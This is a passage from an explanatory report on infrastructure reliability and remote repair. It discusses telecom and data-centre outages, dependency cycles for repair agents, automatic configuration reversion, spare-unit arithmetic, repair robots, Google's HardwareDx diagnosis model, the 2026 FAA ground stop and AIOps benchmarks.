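Telecoms companies are especially exposed to this problem because they tend to manage their networks over those same networks. In July 2022 staff at Rogers, a Canadian operator, deleted a filter that limited how much routing information reached the core of its network. The core routers crashed, and more than 12 million customers lost service. Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), a review for Canada's telecoms regulator, found that the network for managing the equipment ran over the failed core. Rogers had to send people to the routers, and also send them SIM cards from other operators because their phones used the Rogers network too. Finding the cause took about 14 hours, and the outage lasted 26.

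Xona Partners concluded that limiting the amount of routing information each core router accepted could have prevented the failure. The Australian operator Optus had such limits in November 2023 but still needed site visits to recover from an outage. iTnews' *Optus attributes outage to bad router data from peer* reports that a flood of routing changes exceeded the limits on key routers, which disconnected from the core to protect themselves. Staff had to reboot around 100 devices by hand at 14 locations, according to Parliament of Australia's *Optus' response to the network outage*. Most of the network was back about 12 hours after the trigger. The routers' disconnection had also cut the connection that Optus's engineers needed. A limit that discards the excess information and leaves the management connection open would suit remote repair better.

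The same loss of control can affect power equipment. In December 2025 a cyberattack damaged controllers at the normally unstaffed substations that connect at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms to the grid. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* from CERT Polska, one of Poland's national computer-security teams, says that the farms kept generating electricity, but the grid companies could no longer communicate with them or control them remotely. A controller that can't start also can't accept replacement software over the network, so someone would normally have to visit the substation before remote control could be restored.

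A heat and power plant attacked on the same day had operators available, who returned its controllers to factory settings and reloaded backup copies of the control programs, according to CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*. The outage was short, and customers lost neither heat nor electricity. The reset also erased the controllers' logs, so investigators lost evidence. Another controller at the plant would not start even after a factory reset. Manufacturing Business Technology's *Poland Energy Sector Cyber Incident Highlights OT and ICS Security Gaps* lists permanent damage to field devices among the lessons of the case.

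### Finding a circular dependency

A software agent running Facebook's network in 2021 would have had the same trouble as the engineers, and it could not have driven to a data centre. A language-model agent may need even more than the engineers did. It needs power, a login and the tools through which it reads logs and sends commands. If another company hosts the model, it also needs an internet connection before it can decide anything. If any of these relies on the failed equipment, the agent has a circular dependency, because it can't repair the equipment until the equipment works again.

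Operators can look for such dependencies in advance by drawing a graph in which each item is a box with arrows to everything it needs. They start with the equipment the agent is supposed to restore and draw arrows to the agent and anything else the repair requires, then do the same for each new box. A path along the arrows that returns to its starting point is a cycle.

In an invented example, the agent has to restore the server hall's core switch, which carries nearly all the hall's traffic. The agent can log in to the switch through a console server.

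| Item | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Core switch, after a bad change | Agent, console server |
| Agent | Hosted model, login service, power |
| Hosted model | Internet link |
| Internet link | Core switch |
| Login service | DNS |
| DNS | Core switch |
| Console server | Power |
| Power | Nothing else in the table |

In one dependency cycle, the core switch relies on the agent for repair, the agent relies on a hosted model, and the agent reaches that model over an internet link that runs through the core switch. The cycle does no harm in normal operation, because everything is already running. If the core switch fails, the agent can't reach the model and so can't start the repair.

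Large graphs are hard to check for cycles by eye, but a mechanical test can detect them. The test repeatedly removes any item that needs nothing, deleting both its row and its mentions in other rows, until no more items can be removed. If the table ends up empty, the items can be brought back in the order they were removed. If some rows remain, each remaining item needs another remaining item. Following those needs through a finite list must eventually lead back to an earlier item, so there is at least one cycle.

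In the example, the power row can be removed first, then the console server's, which leaves six. If the operator gives the agent a mobile connection to the hosted model, the model's row can be removed too. The other five remain because the agent needs the login service, the login service needs DNS, and DNS needs the core switch. The operator also has to create an emergency account on the switch, with a password stored where the agent runs. The agent's row can then be removed, followed by the rows for the core switch and everything that depends on it. The stored password is itself a security risk, and someone has to protect it.

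The test finds only the dependencies that someone has written down. The mobile connection, for instance, doesn't help if it uses the network that has failed, as the Rogers staff found with their phones. A good way to check the table is to disconnect the main network in a drill and see whether the agent can still reach the switch. The drill should last longer than any saved login remains valid, or it may miss a dependency on the login service. Before October 2021, Facebook had rehearsed losing entire regions but never the backbone.

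### Keeping a way in

After its outage, Rogers built a separate management network. At some locations it also bought connections from other telecoms companies to reach the consoles of its network equipment. CRTC's *General Information*, the Canadian regulator's file on the outage, includes a July 2026 letter in which Rogers says it has carried out all the measures Xona Partners recommended.

Out-of-band access of this kind works only if it shares no essential part with the main network. Facebook lost its second route along with the first, and some of Google's console servers were down after its July 2026 power failure. A computer that can't start also needs a component beneath the operating system to receive the command. Operators may hesitate to add extra routes because an intruder might use them.

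Staged rollout limits the number of machines that need a site visit. CrowdStrike now tests each new file on a small group of machines, waits for measurements, and then sends it to larger and larger groups. Suppose an operator with 100,000 machines starts with 100 and waits an hour. A file that crashes machines immediately would require 100 site visits instead of 100,000, but a fault that takes two hours to appear would still reach the next group.

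The success of one stage is good evidence for the next only if both make the same change. CrowdStrike's earlier files of the new type had worked because none of them used the 21st field. Rogers was in the sixth phase of a seven-phase upgrade. Its risk-rating system had lowered the rating from high to low because earlier phases had gone well, but the sixth phase made a different change. Facebook's command affected the whole backbone at once, so the company had no chance to notice the mistake in a small first group.

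A local recovery image is a known good copy of a device's software, stored on the device. After a set number of failed starts in a row, such as three, a small start-up program loads this copy instead of the usual one. This needs no network, so it can help when out-of-band access has failed too. The switch has to be automatic. Many of the Windows machines that crashed in 2024 had recovery tools on their disks, but a person had to open them and delete the faulty file. A recovery image also doesn't help if the fault has damaged the start-up program or the storage, or if the device starts normally but with the wrong settings.

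### A ten-minute timer

Timed reversion handles that last case. A router applies a new configuration and goes back to the old one unless it receives confirmation in time. Juniper, a maker of network equipment, calls this "commit confirmed" and sets the timer to ten minutes by default.

Suppose an agent changes a router's traffic filter at 02:00 with a ten-minute timer. The router saves the old configuration, starts the timer and applies the change. If the agent can open a new connection at 02:03 and finds the service working, it confirms the change. The router then cancels the timer and keeps the new filter.

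If the new filter blocks the agent's own connection, the agent can't connect at 02:03 to confirm the change. At 02:10 the router automatically restores the old filter, and the agent reconnects about a minute later. The outage lasts about 11 minutes, and nobody has to travel to the router.

The timer must run on the router, because an agent that has lost its connection can't send the command to revert. The agent should also open a new connection before it confirms the change, since an existing connection may keep working after a change that blocks new ones. A shorter timer limits the outage from a bad change, but it may undo a good change before the agent has finished checking it. If the equipment can tolerate only five minutes without service, a ten-minute timer is too long.

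Rogers had not set up automatic reversion on its routers, and Xona Partners considered it unclear whether reversion would have helped on the routers whose filter was deleted. Core equipment began to fail within two minutes of the change, but the core routers were not fully overwhelmed until minute 15. An engineer who could still log in at minute five might have confirmed the change without checking the core. Without a confirmation, restoring the filter at minute ten might not have restarted core equipment that had already crashed.

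Several kinds of fault are outside the timer's reach:

- Faults that no configuration change caused, such as a power cut or a failed circuit board, because nobody has started a timer.
- Crashes that stop the device from running, as in the CrowdStrike case, because the timer stops too.
- Harm that appears after the confirmation.
- Failures that the change has already caused in other devices.
- Commands that nobody recognises as changes. Facebook's was supposed to measure capacity, so an operator might well have run it without a timer.
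- Physical effects, since restoring an old valve setting does not put back the water that has drained away.

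## Can spare equipment and robots replace the technician?

A timer or recovery image can't repair a broken circuit board. An operator who wants fewer site visits can install spare units in advance, so that a failed one doesn't need immediate repair, or install a machine that does the technician's work. Data-centre companies have tried both.

### How long spares last

Suppose a server hall has ten cooling units and needs eight of them. Nobody visits to make repairs, so a unit that fails stays broken. How long will it take, on average, until fewer than eight work?

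Each unit fails at a rate of λ failures per year. With ten units running, the first failure comes after 1/(10λ) years on average. Nine units remain, so the next failure takes another 1/(9λ) years, and the one after that takes 1/(8λ). The third failure leaves seven units, which is too few. For a hall that runs n units and needs k, the expected time until fewer than k remain is

(1/λ) × (1/k + 1/(k+1) + … + 1/n)

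If a unit lasts five years on average, 1/λ is 5, and the hall lasts 5 × (1/8 + 1/9 + 1/10), or about 1.7 years. With no spares it would last 5/8 of a year, about seven and a half months.

An operator shouldn't schedule visits 1.7 years apart, because the time until the hall needs one varies widely around that average. The hall has about a 27% chance of having fewer than eight working units by the end of the first year. Each additional spare also extends the average by less, because it adds a smaller fraction to the sum. To last five years on average, the hall would need 20 units, 12 of them spare.

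Even these figures are optimistic, because the formula assumes that units don't wear out with age, that they fail independently, and that the others take over perfectly when one fails. The last two assumptions didn't hold in Google's power failure in July 2026. One row of machines failed to switch to the other power feed, and the loss of a single pump controller stopped all the chillers.

Suppose a shared fault stops every cooling unit once in ten years on average. The ten-unit hall then lasts an average of 1.5 years instead of 1.7, a small loss because the spares usually run out first. The 20-unit hall lasts 3.9 years instead of 5.0. No number of spares can raise the average above ten years, so at some point a second pump controller is a better purchase than another chiller.

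### Broken servers on the seabed

In a fail-in-place design, software takes a broken server out of use and nobody replaces it. Microsoft tested this approach in Project Natick, lowering a steel vessel containing more than 850 servers to the seabed off Scotland's Orkney Islands in 2018. Microsoft Research's *Project Natick* describes a sealed vessel full of dry nitrogen, meant to run for up to five years without maintenance. Workers would then raise it and load it with new computers. AI software monitored the servers for signs of failure but could not replace parts.

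Microsoft raised the vessel in July 2020, after just over two years underwater. DCD's *Microsoft confirms Project Natick underwater data center is no more* reports that 6 of its 855 servers had failed (Microsoft puts the total at 864), compared with 8 of 135 similar servers on land. Those failure rates, 0.7% and 5.9%, are the basis for Microsoft's claim that servers in the vessel failed at one-eighth the rate of those on land. With only 14 failures, the true ratio of the land rate to the vessel rate could be anywhere from about 3 to about 30, but chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

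The cause is less certain. Microsoft's researchers believed that nitrogen helped because it is less corrosive than oxygen, and that so did having nobody bump into components. DCD also mentions steady temperatures. The vessel differed from the land site in all these ways at once, so the comparison can't separate their effects. If the absence of people did help, then technicians on land cause some of the faults they repair.

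At the undersea failure rate, the vessel would have lost about 14 servers in five years, and an operator can easily do without that many. A fault in the cooling system or the cable to shore would have been far more serious, since every server needed both. Microsoft reported that retrieving the vessel took a full day and required a barge with winches and unusually calm seas. Storm waves at the site can exceed 60 feet.

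Microsoft no longer builds undersea data centres. Noelle Walsh, who ran its data-centre operations, told DCD in 2024 that the trial had worked and that the company would use the lessons elsewhere.

Chinese companies have continued with the idea. Zhang's *World's First 'Offshore Wind Direct-Linked' Underwater Data Center Goes Online in Shanghai* (2026) reports that the first phase of an undersea data centre near Shanghai was in operation by February 2026. Caixin Global's *Beneath the Sea, China Tests the Future of AI Power* (2026) describes a submerged cabin for the servers and a platform above the water for the power equipment, an arrangement that greatly reduces maintenance costs. This division is sensible because one failed server matters little, while a fault in the power equipment could stop them all. Repairing the submerged part may still require lifting an entire module to the surface,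 as MERICS's *China commercializing energy efficient underwater data centers* notes.

### Mirrors that bypass a broken rack

Leaving a dead machine in place is harder when thousands of chips work in step on one calculation. In Google's older training computers, fixed cables joined each chip to its neighbours, so a job needed an unbroken block of healthy chips. For the fourth generation of its TPUs, the AI chips it designs, Google put 64 chips in each rack and linked the racks through optical circuit switches. Tiny mirrors in each switch tilt to send light from one fibre into another, and can change the connection within milliseconds. *TPU v4* (2023) compares the switch to a plugboard that skips failed units.

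Zu, Ghaffarkhah and colleagues (2024), in *Resiliency at Scale*, describe what happens when a machine fails. It is all conventional software, with no AI agent:

1. A monitoring program on the machine detects the fault and alerts the scheduler, the software that assigns work to machines.
2. The scheduler stops the affected job, which saves its progress first if it can.
3. The scheduler picks a set of healthy racks, which can be anywhere in the computer. Another program has the switches turn their mirrors to connect them.
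4. The machines run a short test, and the job resumes from its last saved state.
5. The faulty machine goes to a repair process, in which software diagnoses the fault and a technician helps if necessary.

The first four steps are a workaround. Zu and colleagues report that the system was available 99.98% of the time, but that figure is a poor guide to how many machines were broken. On average, 0.08% of the machines failed each day, which is almost one a day in a computer with 1,024 machines.

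The spares formula gives a rough estimate of how long the computer could run without repairs. A rack contains 16 machines and drops out if one of them fails, so about 1.28% of racks fail each day. If every failure were permanent and a job needed 50 of the 64 racks, the computer would fall below 50 healthy racks after about three weeks on average. Some of the failures must have needed only a restart, so it would actually last longer. Google's machines failed at a rate of about 29% a year, compared with about 0.3% for Natick's servers, although Natick's figure includes only broken servers.

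Google's later Ironwood computer has 144 racks. It can run four large jobs of 32 racks each and keep 16 racks as substitutes, according to Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood*. Vasudev and Pichika (2026), in *Cluster-level reliability for trillion-parameter models on TPUs*, calculate how many racks a customer can count on. If each rack is healthy with probability p, independently of the others, the probability that at least k of n are healthy is

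P(at least k) = Σ C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to n

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i racks from n. Vasudev and Pichika conclude that at least 130 racks will be available 95% of the time. For a job that needs 99% availability, they suggest using 125.

These two figures are slightly inconsistent. If 130 racks are available 95% of the time and failures are independent, the formula gives at least 127 racks at the 99% level. Google may have rounded down to a convenient size, or it may have allowed for faults that affect several racks at once. The calculation also assumes that technicians keep making repairs, because p is the share of time a rack is healthy with ongoing repair. If repairs stopped, p would fall month by month.

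In the fourth-generation computer, every rack has fibres running to all 48 optical switches, so the failure of one switch affects every rack. By Zu and colleagues' figures, one of the 48 fails about once every seven weeks. Jobs can send their data around the missing links, but doing so slowed the nine workloads that Zu and colleagues tested by 0.5% to 8.6%. Google prioritises switch repairs over other repairs.

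### Robots in the server hall

Since spares only postpone a repair, Microsoft Research has been building robots to carry it out. Hong, Sarantopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Self-maintaining [networked] systems*, adapt the levels used for self-driving cars:

- **Level 0:** technicians do everything by hand.
- **Level 1:** technicians operate devices that help them.
- **Level 2:** machines do particular tasks by themselves under supervision, or a person controls them remotely.
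- **Level 3:** machines complete whole jobs with limited supervision.
- **Level 4:** machines do every repair in the data centre without supervision.

Hong and colleagues placed their own research between Levels 2 and 3 and thought an entire data centre run this way was many years off.

They started with optical transceivers, the plug-in modules that convert electrical signals to light and back. When a network link fails, a technician usually begins by pulling out the transceiver, waiting a few seconds and pushing it back in. This is called reseating, and it works surprisingly often. If the link fails again soon afterwards, the technician cleans the transceiver and the end of the fibre. The next steps are to replace the transceiver, then the cable, and finally the network card or switch. The order resembles Autopilot's, but every step requires physically handling the equipment.

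One of the prototype robots reseats transceivers. Its narrow gripper slides between cables and eases them apart, while a camera system guides it to the right port. A second robot detaches the fibre, inspects it, cleans it and reattaches it. Both use computer vision, and neither is a language-model agent. If the cleaning robot can't get a connector to pass inspection, it signals that it needs human help.

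| Task | Published performance | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Reseat a transceiver | Hong and colleagues give no success rate | Prototype in 2024 |
| Inspect and clean a connector | Under 30 seconds to inspect eight fibres, and a few minutes for the whole job; no success rate | Prototype in 2024 |
| Swap a broken transceiver for a spare | No results | Hong and colleagues describe it as possible |
| Move a fibre to another port on a patch panel, a board where many fibres meet | Hong and colleagues give no figures | Several companies, including Telescent, sell robotic panels; Nokia Bell Labs demonstrated a mobile robot in 2023 |
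| Lay a new fibre through the hall | No results | Not a focus in 2024 |

In August 2026, Microsoft Research still described its robots as under development and now included fibre installation among their tasks. A robotic patch panel, by contrast, works around a fault by moving the connection to another fibre, much as Google's mirrors do.

Robots could still save a lot of time, because a robot already in the row could start a repair at once. Hong and colleagues say that a physical repair in a data centre usually takes days, or hours if it is urgent. Much of that must be waiting, since a robot needs only minutes to clean a connector.

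Power-line robots still need a crew to travel to the site. In the 2000s the Canadian utility Hydro-Québec developed LineScout, a remotely controlled robot that rolls along live high-voltage lines, crosses obstacles and can carry tools for jobs such as tightening bolts. It spares people some dangerous work, but a crew has to bring it to the line, install it and operate it.

### What robots still need

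A robot is an actuator, so the same five questions apply to it as to a valve. It needs power and a working command path, and it must be able to reach the fault. Large data centres use tens of different transceiver designs, which vary in the shape and stiffness of the end that a hand or gripper holds. Hong and colleagues want manufacturers to standardise these designs. They also prefer many small robots to one humanoid, partly because racks are tall and the cables are too dense for fingers. Their 2024 prototypes worked within a single rack, so covering a hall would require many robots or a way to move them between racks.

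A robot also needs spare parts, and someone has to restock them when they run out. In the hall with ten cooling units, suppose a robot could immediately replace each failed unit from a shelf of ten spares. The spares would last five years on average, and the hall would keep running for another 1.7 years after that, or 6.7 years in total. Running all 20 units at once would give the hall only 5.0 years, because units wear out when they run but not when they sit on a shelf. The 6.7-year figure assumes that the robot never breaks down or ruins a spare.

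Automated laboratories have a similar problem. *Automating Care by Self-maintainability for Full Laboratory Automation* (2025) notes that these laboratories still rely heavily on people to restock supplies, check that items are in the right place, teach the machines and deal with errors. Hong and colleagues write that they don't want today's data-centre technicians to become technicians for robots.

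A robot can also do damage. Moving one fibre to reach another can interrupt traffic on both, or even cause a permanent fault. Hong and colleagues argue that robots could make this easier to manage, because a robot can report which cables it is about to touch so that software can move traffic off them first. This would limit the disruption, but a fibre could still break.

The risk grows if robots do more work than people did. Hong and colleagues suggest that after several transceivers on a switch have needed reseating, a robot could reseat all the others as a precaution. Suppose it reseats 32 transceivers and this prevents two failures over the next year. If each reseating has a 1% chance of causing a new fault, the robot causes 0.32 faults on average and the work is worthwhile. At 6.25% it causes as many faults as it prevents, and at 10% it causes 3.2 faults to prevent two. Hong and colleagues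 don't report how often their robot causes damage, so we can't tell whether the precaution would be worthwhile. An agent that orders such work also has to choose the right part, and the robot must not injure anyone working nearby.

Walsh was cautious when DCD asked whether robots could run data centres without people. She said Microsoft still needed people and was mainly interested in using robots to move new servers that were too heavy to push by hand.

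Rare jobs are another reason to keep technicians. A robot that cleans fibre connectors couldn't have done any of the manual work that followed Google's cooling failure. For a foreseeable job such as starting the pumps, a second controller would be simpler than a robot that can turn a switch. Jobs such as inspecting the power panels are harder to plan for, so Google would still have had to send a technician that night.

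## Can an agent tell a physical fault from a software fault?

An agent can often tell a physical fault from a software fault if someone has built tests that give different results for each. The symptom alone usually isn't enough, for an agent or a person. For example, a server that needs a restart and one that needs a new power supply both fail to respond over the network.

An agent that guesses wrong either sends a technician to a machine that needed only a restart or keeps sending commands to a broken one.

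### One symptom, several causes

Each row of this table pairs two faults that have the same symptom. The last column gives a check that could separate them.

| Symptom | Possible software fault | Possible physical fault | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A server doesn't answer | Hung operating system | Failed power supply | Is the server drawing any current? |
| A network link loses data | A setting that discards too much traffic | Dirty optical connector | How much light reaches the far end? |
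| A valve doesn't respond to commands | The controller uses the wrong address | Jammed valve | Does the valve's motor draw current when the command goes out? |
| A temperature reading never changes | A program keeps displaying an old value | Stuck sensor | Does the reading's time stamp advance? |

Every check adds information that the symptom doesn't contain. Rereading the error log would not help, because physical and software faults can leave the same entry. Most of the checks need a meter installed beforehand, and without one the agent has to guess or ask a person to look.

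Physical faults can also look like bugs. A processor core that occasionally miscalculates will corrupt whatever program is running on it, so engineers tend to look for a bug in that program. Google engineers wrote in 2021 that they were finding a few such cores per several thousand machines.

Sensors can also fail. In *The Troubleshooter That Never Sleeps*, Xue, Sun and colleagues (2026) give the example of a detector buried in a road that sends the same value all day, regardless of traffic. Software that relies on it will set the traffic lights badly, and a prediction model trained on its data will get worse. Xue and colleagues propose using a group of language-model agents. One flags the constant reading as suspicious, another compares it with nearby sensors and cameras, and the agents then replace the bad data with an estimate from those neighbouring devices. The comparison should also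 help distinguish a broken camera from a traffic jam.

A constant reading is weaker evidence of a fault in a server hall, because a good control loop is supposed to keep the temperature constant. Comparing neighbouring sensors can also mislead, because if they all report through one failed gateway, they will agree with one another and all be wrong.

Partial faults are harder still, because the equipment usually passes its health checks. If a damaged link randomly loses 1% of packets, a health check that sends five packets will lose none of them 95% of the time (0.99⁵). The check would need to send about 300 packets to have a 95% chance of losing at least one. A transfer of 200 packets, meanwhile, will lose at least one 87% of the time. Users complain that the service is slow while the monitoring system shows a working link, so an agent may well conclude that the fault is in the application.

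A successful restart doesn't rule out a physical fault, since a chip that fails only when hot may have cooled during the restart.

### A forced installation in Arkansas

On 13 November 2026, a technician for the contractor L3Harris installed a network device at a remote radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas. That afternoon, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) halted departures across the country for more than four hours. No AI agent was involved, but one could make the same kind of mistake.

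L3Harris runs the network that carries radio and radar signals between remote sites and air-traffic control centres. It was replacing an old copper line with optical fibre, which was supposed to be a routine job. The new device, made by Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), lets older equipment exchange data with newer digital equipment.

The FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, gave Congress his account on 1 December. According to FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says*, and to WSVN's *FAA leader explains how faulty technology in Arkansas disrupted air traffic*, it went like this:

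1. On 21 October a technician tried to install the device, failed and suspended the work.
2. On 13 November he tried again and had considerable difficulty. The main fibre line had a fault that prevented the device from configuring itself properly, but he didn't know about the fault.
3. He "forced it through".
4. This set off a flood of messages over the backup copper line, which spread across the network.
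5. Radio and radar signals became unreliable at 17 of the 22 en-route centres, which direct aircraft at high altitude.

The flood was about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, according to MeriTalk. L3Harris contained it by blocking the El Dorado site and a radar site in Amarillo, Texas, where similar equipment had been installed about three weeks earlier. The FAA also disabled the broadcasting function on the routers where the flood began and, as a precaution, on about 60 others. Flights resumed at 8:15 p.m. Eastern time, four hours and 45 minutes after the trouble started.

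People could do this without knowing the cause, but they had to know where the messages came from, and finding that out took hours. The Wall Street Journal's *Trump Administration Turns Up Heat on Contractor Behind Nationwide Ground Stop* credits an FAA employee with helping to trace the flood to El Dorado. An agent that can locate a fault quickly could therefore be useful in an emergency even if it can't identify the type of fault.

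The companies and officials involved still disagreed about the cause in early December. L3Harris blamed an incompatibility between two types of router, which it said the change from copper to fibre had made worse, and asked the router's manufacturer to modify the software. HPE replied that its device had worked as configured and that it did not make the router L3Harris wanted changed (Burke (2026), in *L3Harris Technologies*). HPE's chief executive, Antonio Neri, had already said that the device was a simple bridge, not a router, and that someone had unnecessarily enabled multicasting, which sends the same data to many receivers at once (Burke (2026), in *CEO Antonio Neri Says HPE Circuit To Packet Device Worked ‘As Configured’*).

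Cisco, which made the older routers, did not comment publicly. In a report on the failure seen by The Wall Street Journal, it concluded that the two kinds of equipment can work together if properly integrated, and that L3Harris had prolonged the incident by detecting it late.

The transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, told senators on 2 December that the router itself was sound, but that L3Harris had configured it in a way that made messages circulate repeatedly. MeriTalk's *Duffy Seeks Probe of FAA Contractor After Nationwide Ground Stop* reports that he asked his department's inspector general to investigate. He also complained that L3Harris had not handed over its network logs, while L3Harris said that officials had been reading them since 14 November. WSB Radio's *FAA chief says 'bad installation' of router led to nationwide ground stop* notes that Bedford's root-cause analysis was still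 preliminary.

These explanations can all be partly right. Bedford said that three elements had to combine at the same moment, and that they exposed a flaw in the network's design. If so, the failure was partly physical and partly a software fault. Someone has to mend the fibre, and someone else has to change the settings or code that let one site flood the country's network, or it could happen again.

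The technician was an Air Force veteran who had done this work many times, according to WSVN, and the same devices had been installed at least 68 times before without trouble. But he didn't know the condition of the line, and neither would an agent whose only tools are configuration commands. If one command failed, the agent could try another, and overriding the error might seem like the obvious next step if a command allowed it.

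Repeated failure is itself evidence, though. Suppose one fibre line in 20 is faulty and no installation succeeds on a faulty line, while one installation in 20 fails on a good line for some other reason (these figures are invented). Before the first attempt, the chance of a bad line is 5%. After a failed attempt it is

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05) ≈ 51%

After one failed attempt to configure a device, a physical fault goes from unlikely to about as likely as not. The agent should then order a line test, or ask a person for one, before it tries to configure the device again.

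### A map of the machine

Google has built something close to the test the technician needed, though it works only inside a single server. *HardwareDx* (Wen, Markowitz and colleagues, 2026) describes a learned model that had run for six months on more than 50 of Google's AI clusters. The model decides which part needs attention, and a technician then carries out the repair. It is not a language-model agent and has no tools for exploring the machine.

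When Google's monitoring finds a problem with a server, Google takes the server out of service and tests it for many hours. The tests classify it as healthy or unhealthy and produce many measurements. An unhealthy server has more than 100 parts that a technician could replace, with several possible actions for each.

HardwareDx represents the server as a graph. Each part is a node, and so are smaller pieces such as a port on a processor. Links between nodes follow the physical connections, so a cable's node joins the nodes of the two ports it plugs into. Each measurement is also a node, attached to the part that produced it. The measurements include:

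- results of the diagnostic tests, such as a clock speed below its limit;
- sensor readings, such as temperature, power and fan speed;
- data rates between parts, and calculation speed;
- error messages from logs;
- repairs that technicians have already tried.

The median graph for a server with Nvidia's H100 chips has 1,613 nodes. Measurements that belong to no particular part are attached to a node called "software". The model can pick this node as the faulty one, just as it can pick a hardware part, so it makes no separate choice between software and hardware.

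The model first turns the data at each node into a list of numbers. A language model does this for text, so an error message that gets a slightly different name in a software update still produces similar numbers. The model then updates each node from its neighbours, roughly according to

new hᵢ = σ( Σⱼ αᵢⱼ · W hⱼ )

where hⱼ is the list of numbers at a neighbouring node j, W is a table of learned weights, αᵢⱼ is how much weight node j gets, and σ is a simple non-linear function. After several rounds, the numbers at each node reflect conditions several connections away. Other layers, of the kind used in language models, connect every node directly to every other, because some faults show up as many as eight connections from their cause.

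This structure matters when a server reports that two of its graphics processors (GPUs) are missing. If both are on the same chain of internal connections, the fault is probably in that chain. Otherwise, it is more likely in the GPUs or the board that holds them. When more than two are missing, the model usually attributes the fault to that board or the software. Among servers with several GPUs missing, it recommended work on the connections in 76.3% of cases, on GPUs in 8.5%, on the board in 6.8%, and on software alone in 8.5%. If these recommendations were right, a rule that always sent a technician to replace missing GPUs would have been wrong most of the time.

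HardwareDx also does better than Google's older rules when one fault causes the symptoms of another. Some servers showed both memory errors and slow internal connections. The older rules treated these as two faults and ordered repairs for both. HardwareDx learned to repair the memory first, and an investigation confirmed that faulty memory had been slowing the connections.

### Three predictions

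For each part c and each possible action a, such as reseating or replacing the part, HardwareDx makes three predictions:

1. **P_faulty(c)**, the probability that the part is faulty. The model learns this from past cases in which experts marked the faulty parts.
2. **P_prop(c, a)**, the probability that technicians would take this action in this situation. The model learns this from records of what they did.
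3. **P_succ(c, a)**, the probability that the server passes its next test after this action. The model learns this from the results of past repairs.

In the simpler method, HardwareDx uses only P_faulty. If this exceeds 0.5, it treats the part as faulty and follows a fixed plan for that type of part. For a suspect processor, for example, the plan is to reseat it, then replace it, then replace the motherboard.

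The other way uses the second and third predictions. If the server will probably pass its next test with no work on the part, HardwareDx leaves the part alone. This avoids replacing hardware because of a temporary software fault that a reboot would clear. Otherwise, it discards any action that technicians would rarely take, because the model has few examples of such actions and can greatly overestimate their success. It then picks the remaining action with the highest P_succ. Wen and colleagues warn that without this safeguard, the system might give an instruction to swap a high-voltage part while the power is on.

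After the repair, the server goes through the tests again, and if it fails, the cycle repeats. If the HardwareDx service is down, the older hand-written rules take over. After a set number of failed attempts, the case goes to expert technicians.

### How good is it?

Wen and colleagues report precision and recall both above 95% for classifying parts as faulty or sound. Precision is the share of parts flagged as faulty that really are faulty, and recall is the share of faulty parts that are flagged. If both figures were exactly 95%, a classifier checking a set with 1,000 faulty parts would flag 950 of them, miss 50, and wrongly flag 50 sound parts.

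A live test also compared the new system with the older rules, with each server randomly assigned to one or the other. The TPU column covers a newly introduced model.

| | H100 servers | TPU servers |
|---|---|---|
| Servers assigned to HardwareDx | 50% | 20% |
| Repair cases in the analysis | 225 | 2,567 |
| Reduction in average downtime | 18.3% (± 7.6) | 16.1% (± 2.6) |
| Cases diagnosed without an expert, old rules | 83.1% | 72.9% |
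| Cases diagnosed without an expert, HardwareDx | 93.9% | 82.8% |

The ± figures are one standard error, and a 95% confidence interval is about twice as wide. The true reduction could therefore be about 3% to 33% for H100 servers and 11% to 21% for TPU servers, which makes the TPU result much more convincing. Both ranges may be slightly too narrow, because Wen and colleagues randomized whole servers but counted repair cases, and cases from the same server are not independent.

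This is strong evidence by the standards of the field. It comes from a randomised comparison in production, where the method beat rules that engineers had developed over years. The reduction of 16% to 18% is smaller than the 95% precision might suggest because most of a repair consists of testing the server and waiting for a technician. A better diagnosis mainly saves the extra testing and waiting that follow a wrong one.

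The accuracy figures call for more caution because "faulty" means that an expert reviewing the records afterward judged the part to be faulty. If a technician reseats three parts at once and the server recovers, no one can tell from the records which one was bad. The third prediction has the same weakness, since all three actions get equal credit for the success. HardwareDx did not rely on that prediction in the live comparison. Wen and colleagues tested it only on 941 past cases. In 63.4% of them, its suggestions included the repairs that finally worked, compared with 56.2% for the existing system.

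Performance also depends on how well Google understands the machine. When Google's H200 servers became generally available, HardwareDx got the whole diagnosis right in 72% of cases. Four months later, with more data, it reached 94%. HardwareDx was still the better choice at launch, when the old rules were right in about 60% of cases. But an operator with new equipment shouldn't expect 95%.

Accurate diagnosis depends on the tests as well as the model. Without the diagnostic test results, HardwareDx's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.97 to 0.35 on one type of TPU server. On H100 servers it fell only to 0.93, because other measurements contained much of the same information. On those TPU servers, the model was mostly interpreting tests that engineers had designed for known kinds of failure.

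Each graph covers only one server, so it would not include a bad fibre between two buildings, like the one in El Dorado. Wen and colleagues also don't say how often HardwareDx confuses software faults with hardware faults, as opposed to confusing one part with another. All the evidence comes from Google's own staff and private records, so outsiders can't check it.

### What the benchmarks leave out

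A language-model agent usually has no such map. It has to work out what is wrong by reading logs and running commands. Researchers have built several public tests of this skill, with these results from 2025:

| Benchmark | Task | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| AIOpsLab (Microsoft and university researchers) | 48 problems in small cloud applications: notice a fault, locate it, explain it or fix it | About 59% |
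| ITBench (IBM) | Incidents in a cloud test system, among other IT tasks | About 14% of incidents resolved |
| OpenRCA (Microsoft and university researchers) | Find the cause of 335 software failures from recorded measurements | About 11% |
| AssetOpsBench (IBM) | About 140 questions on industrial equipment such as chillers, using sensor data, known failure types and work orders | Roughly two-thirds of tasks completed |

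The agents in these tests used models from 2024 and early 2025. Today's models are much better at most kinds of computer work, so the scores are a poor guide to what a current agent can do. They are more useful for showing how much performance depends on the task. In ITBench, the agent must clear the incident, while in many of AIOpsLab's problems it only has to determine whether a fault exists or where it is.

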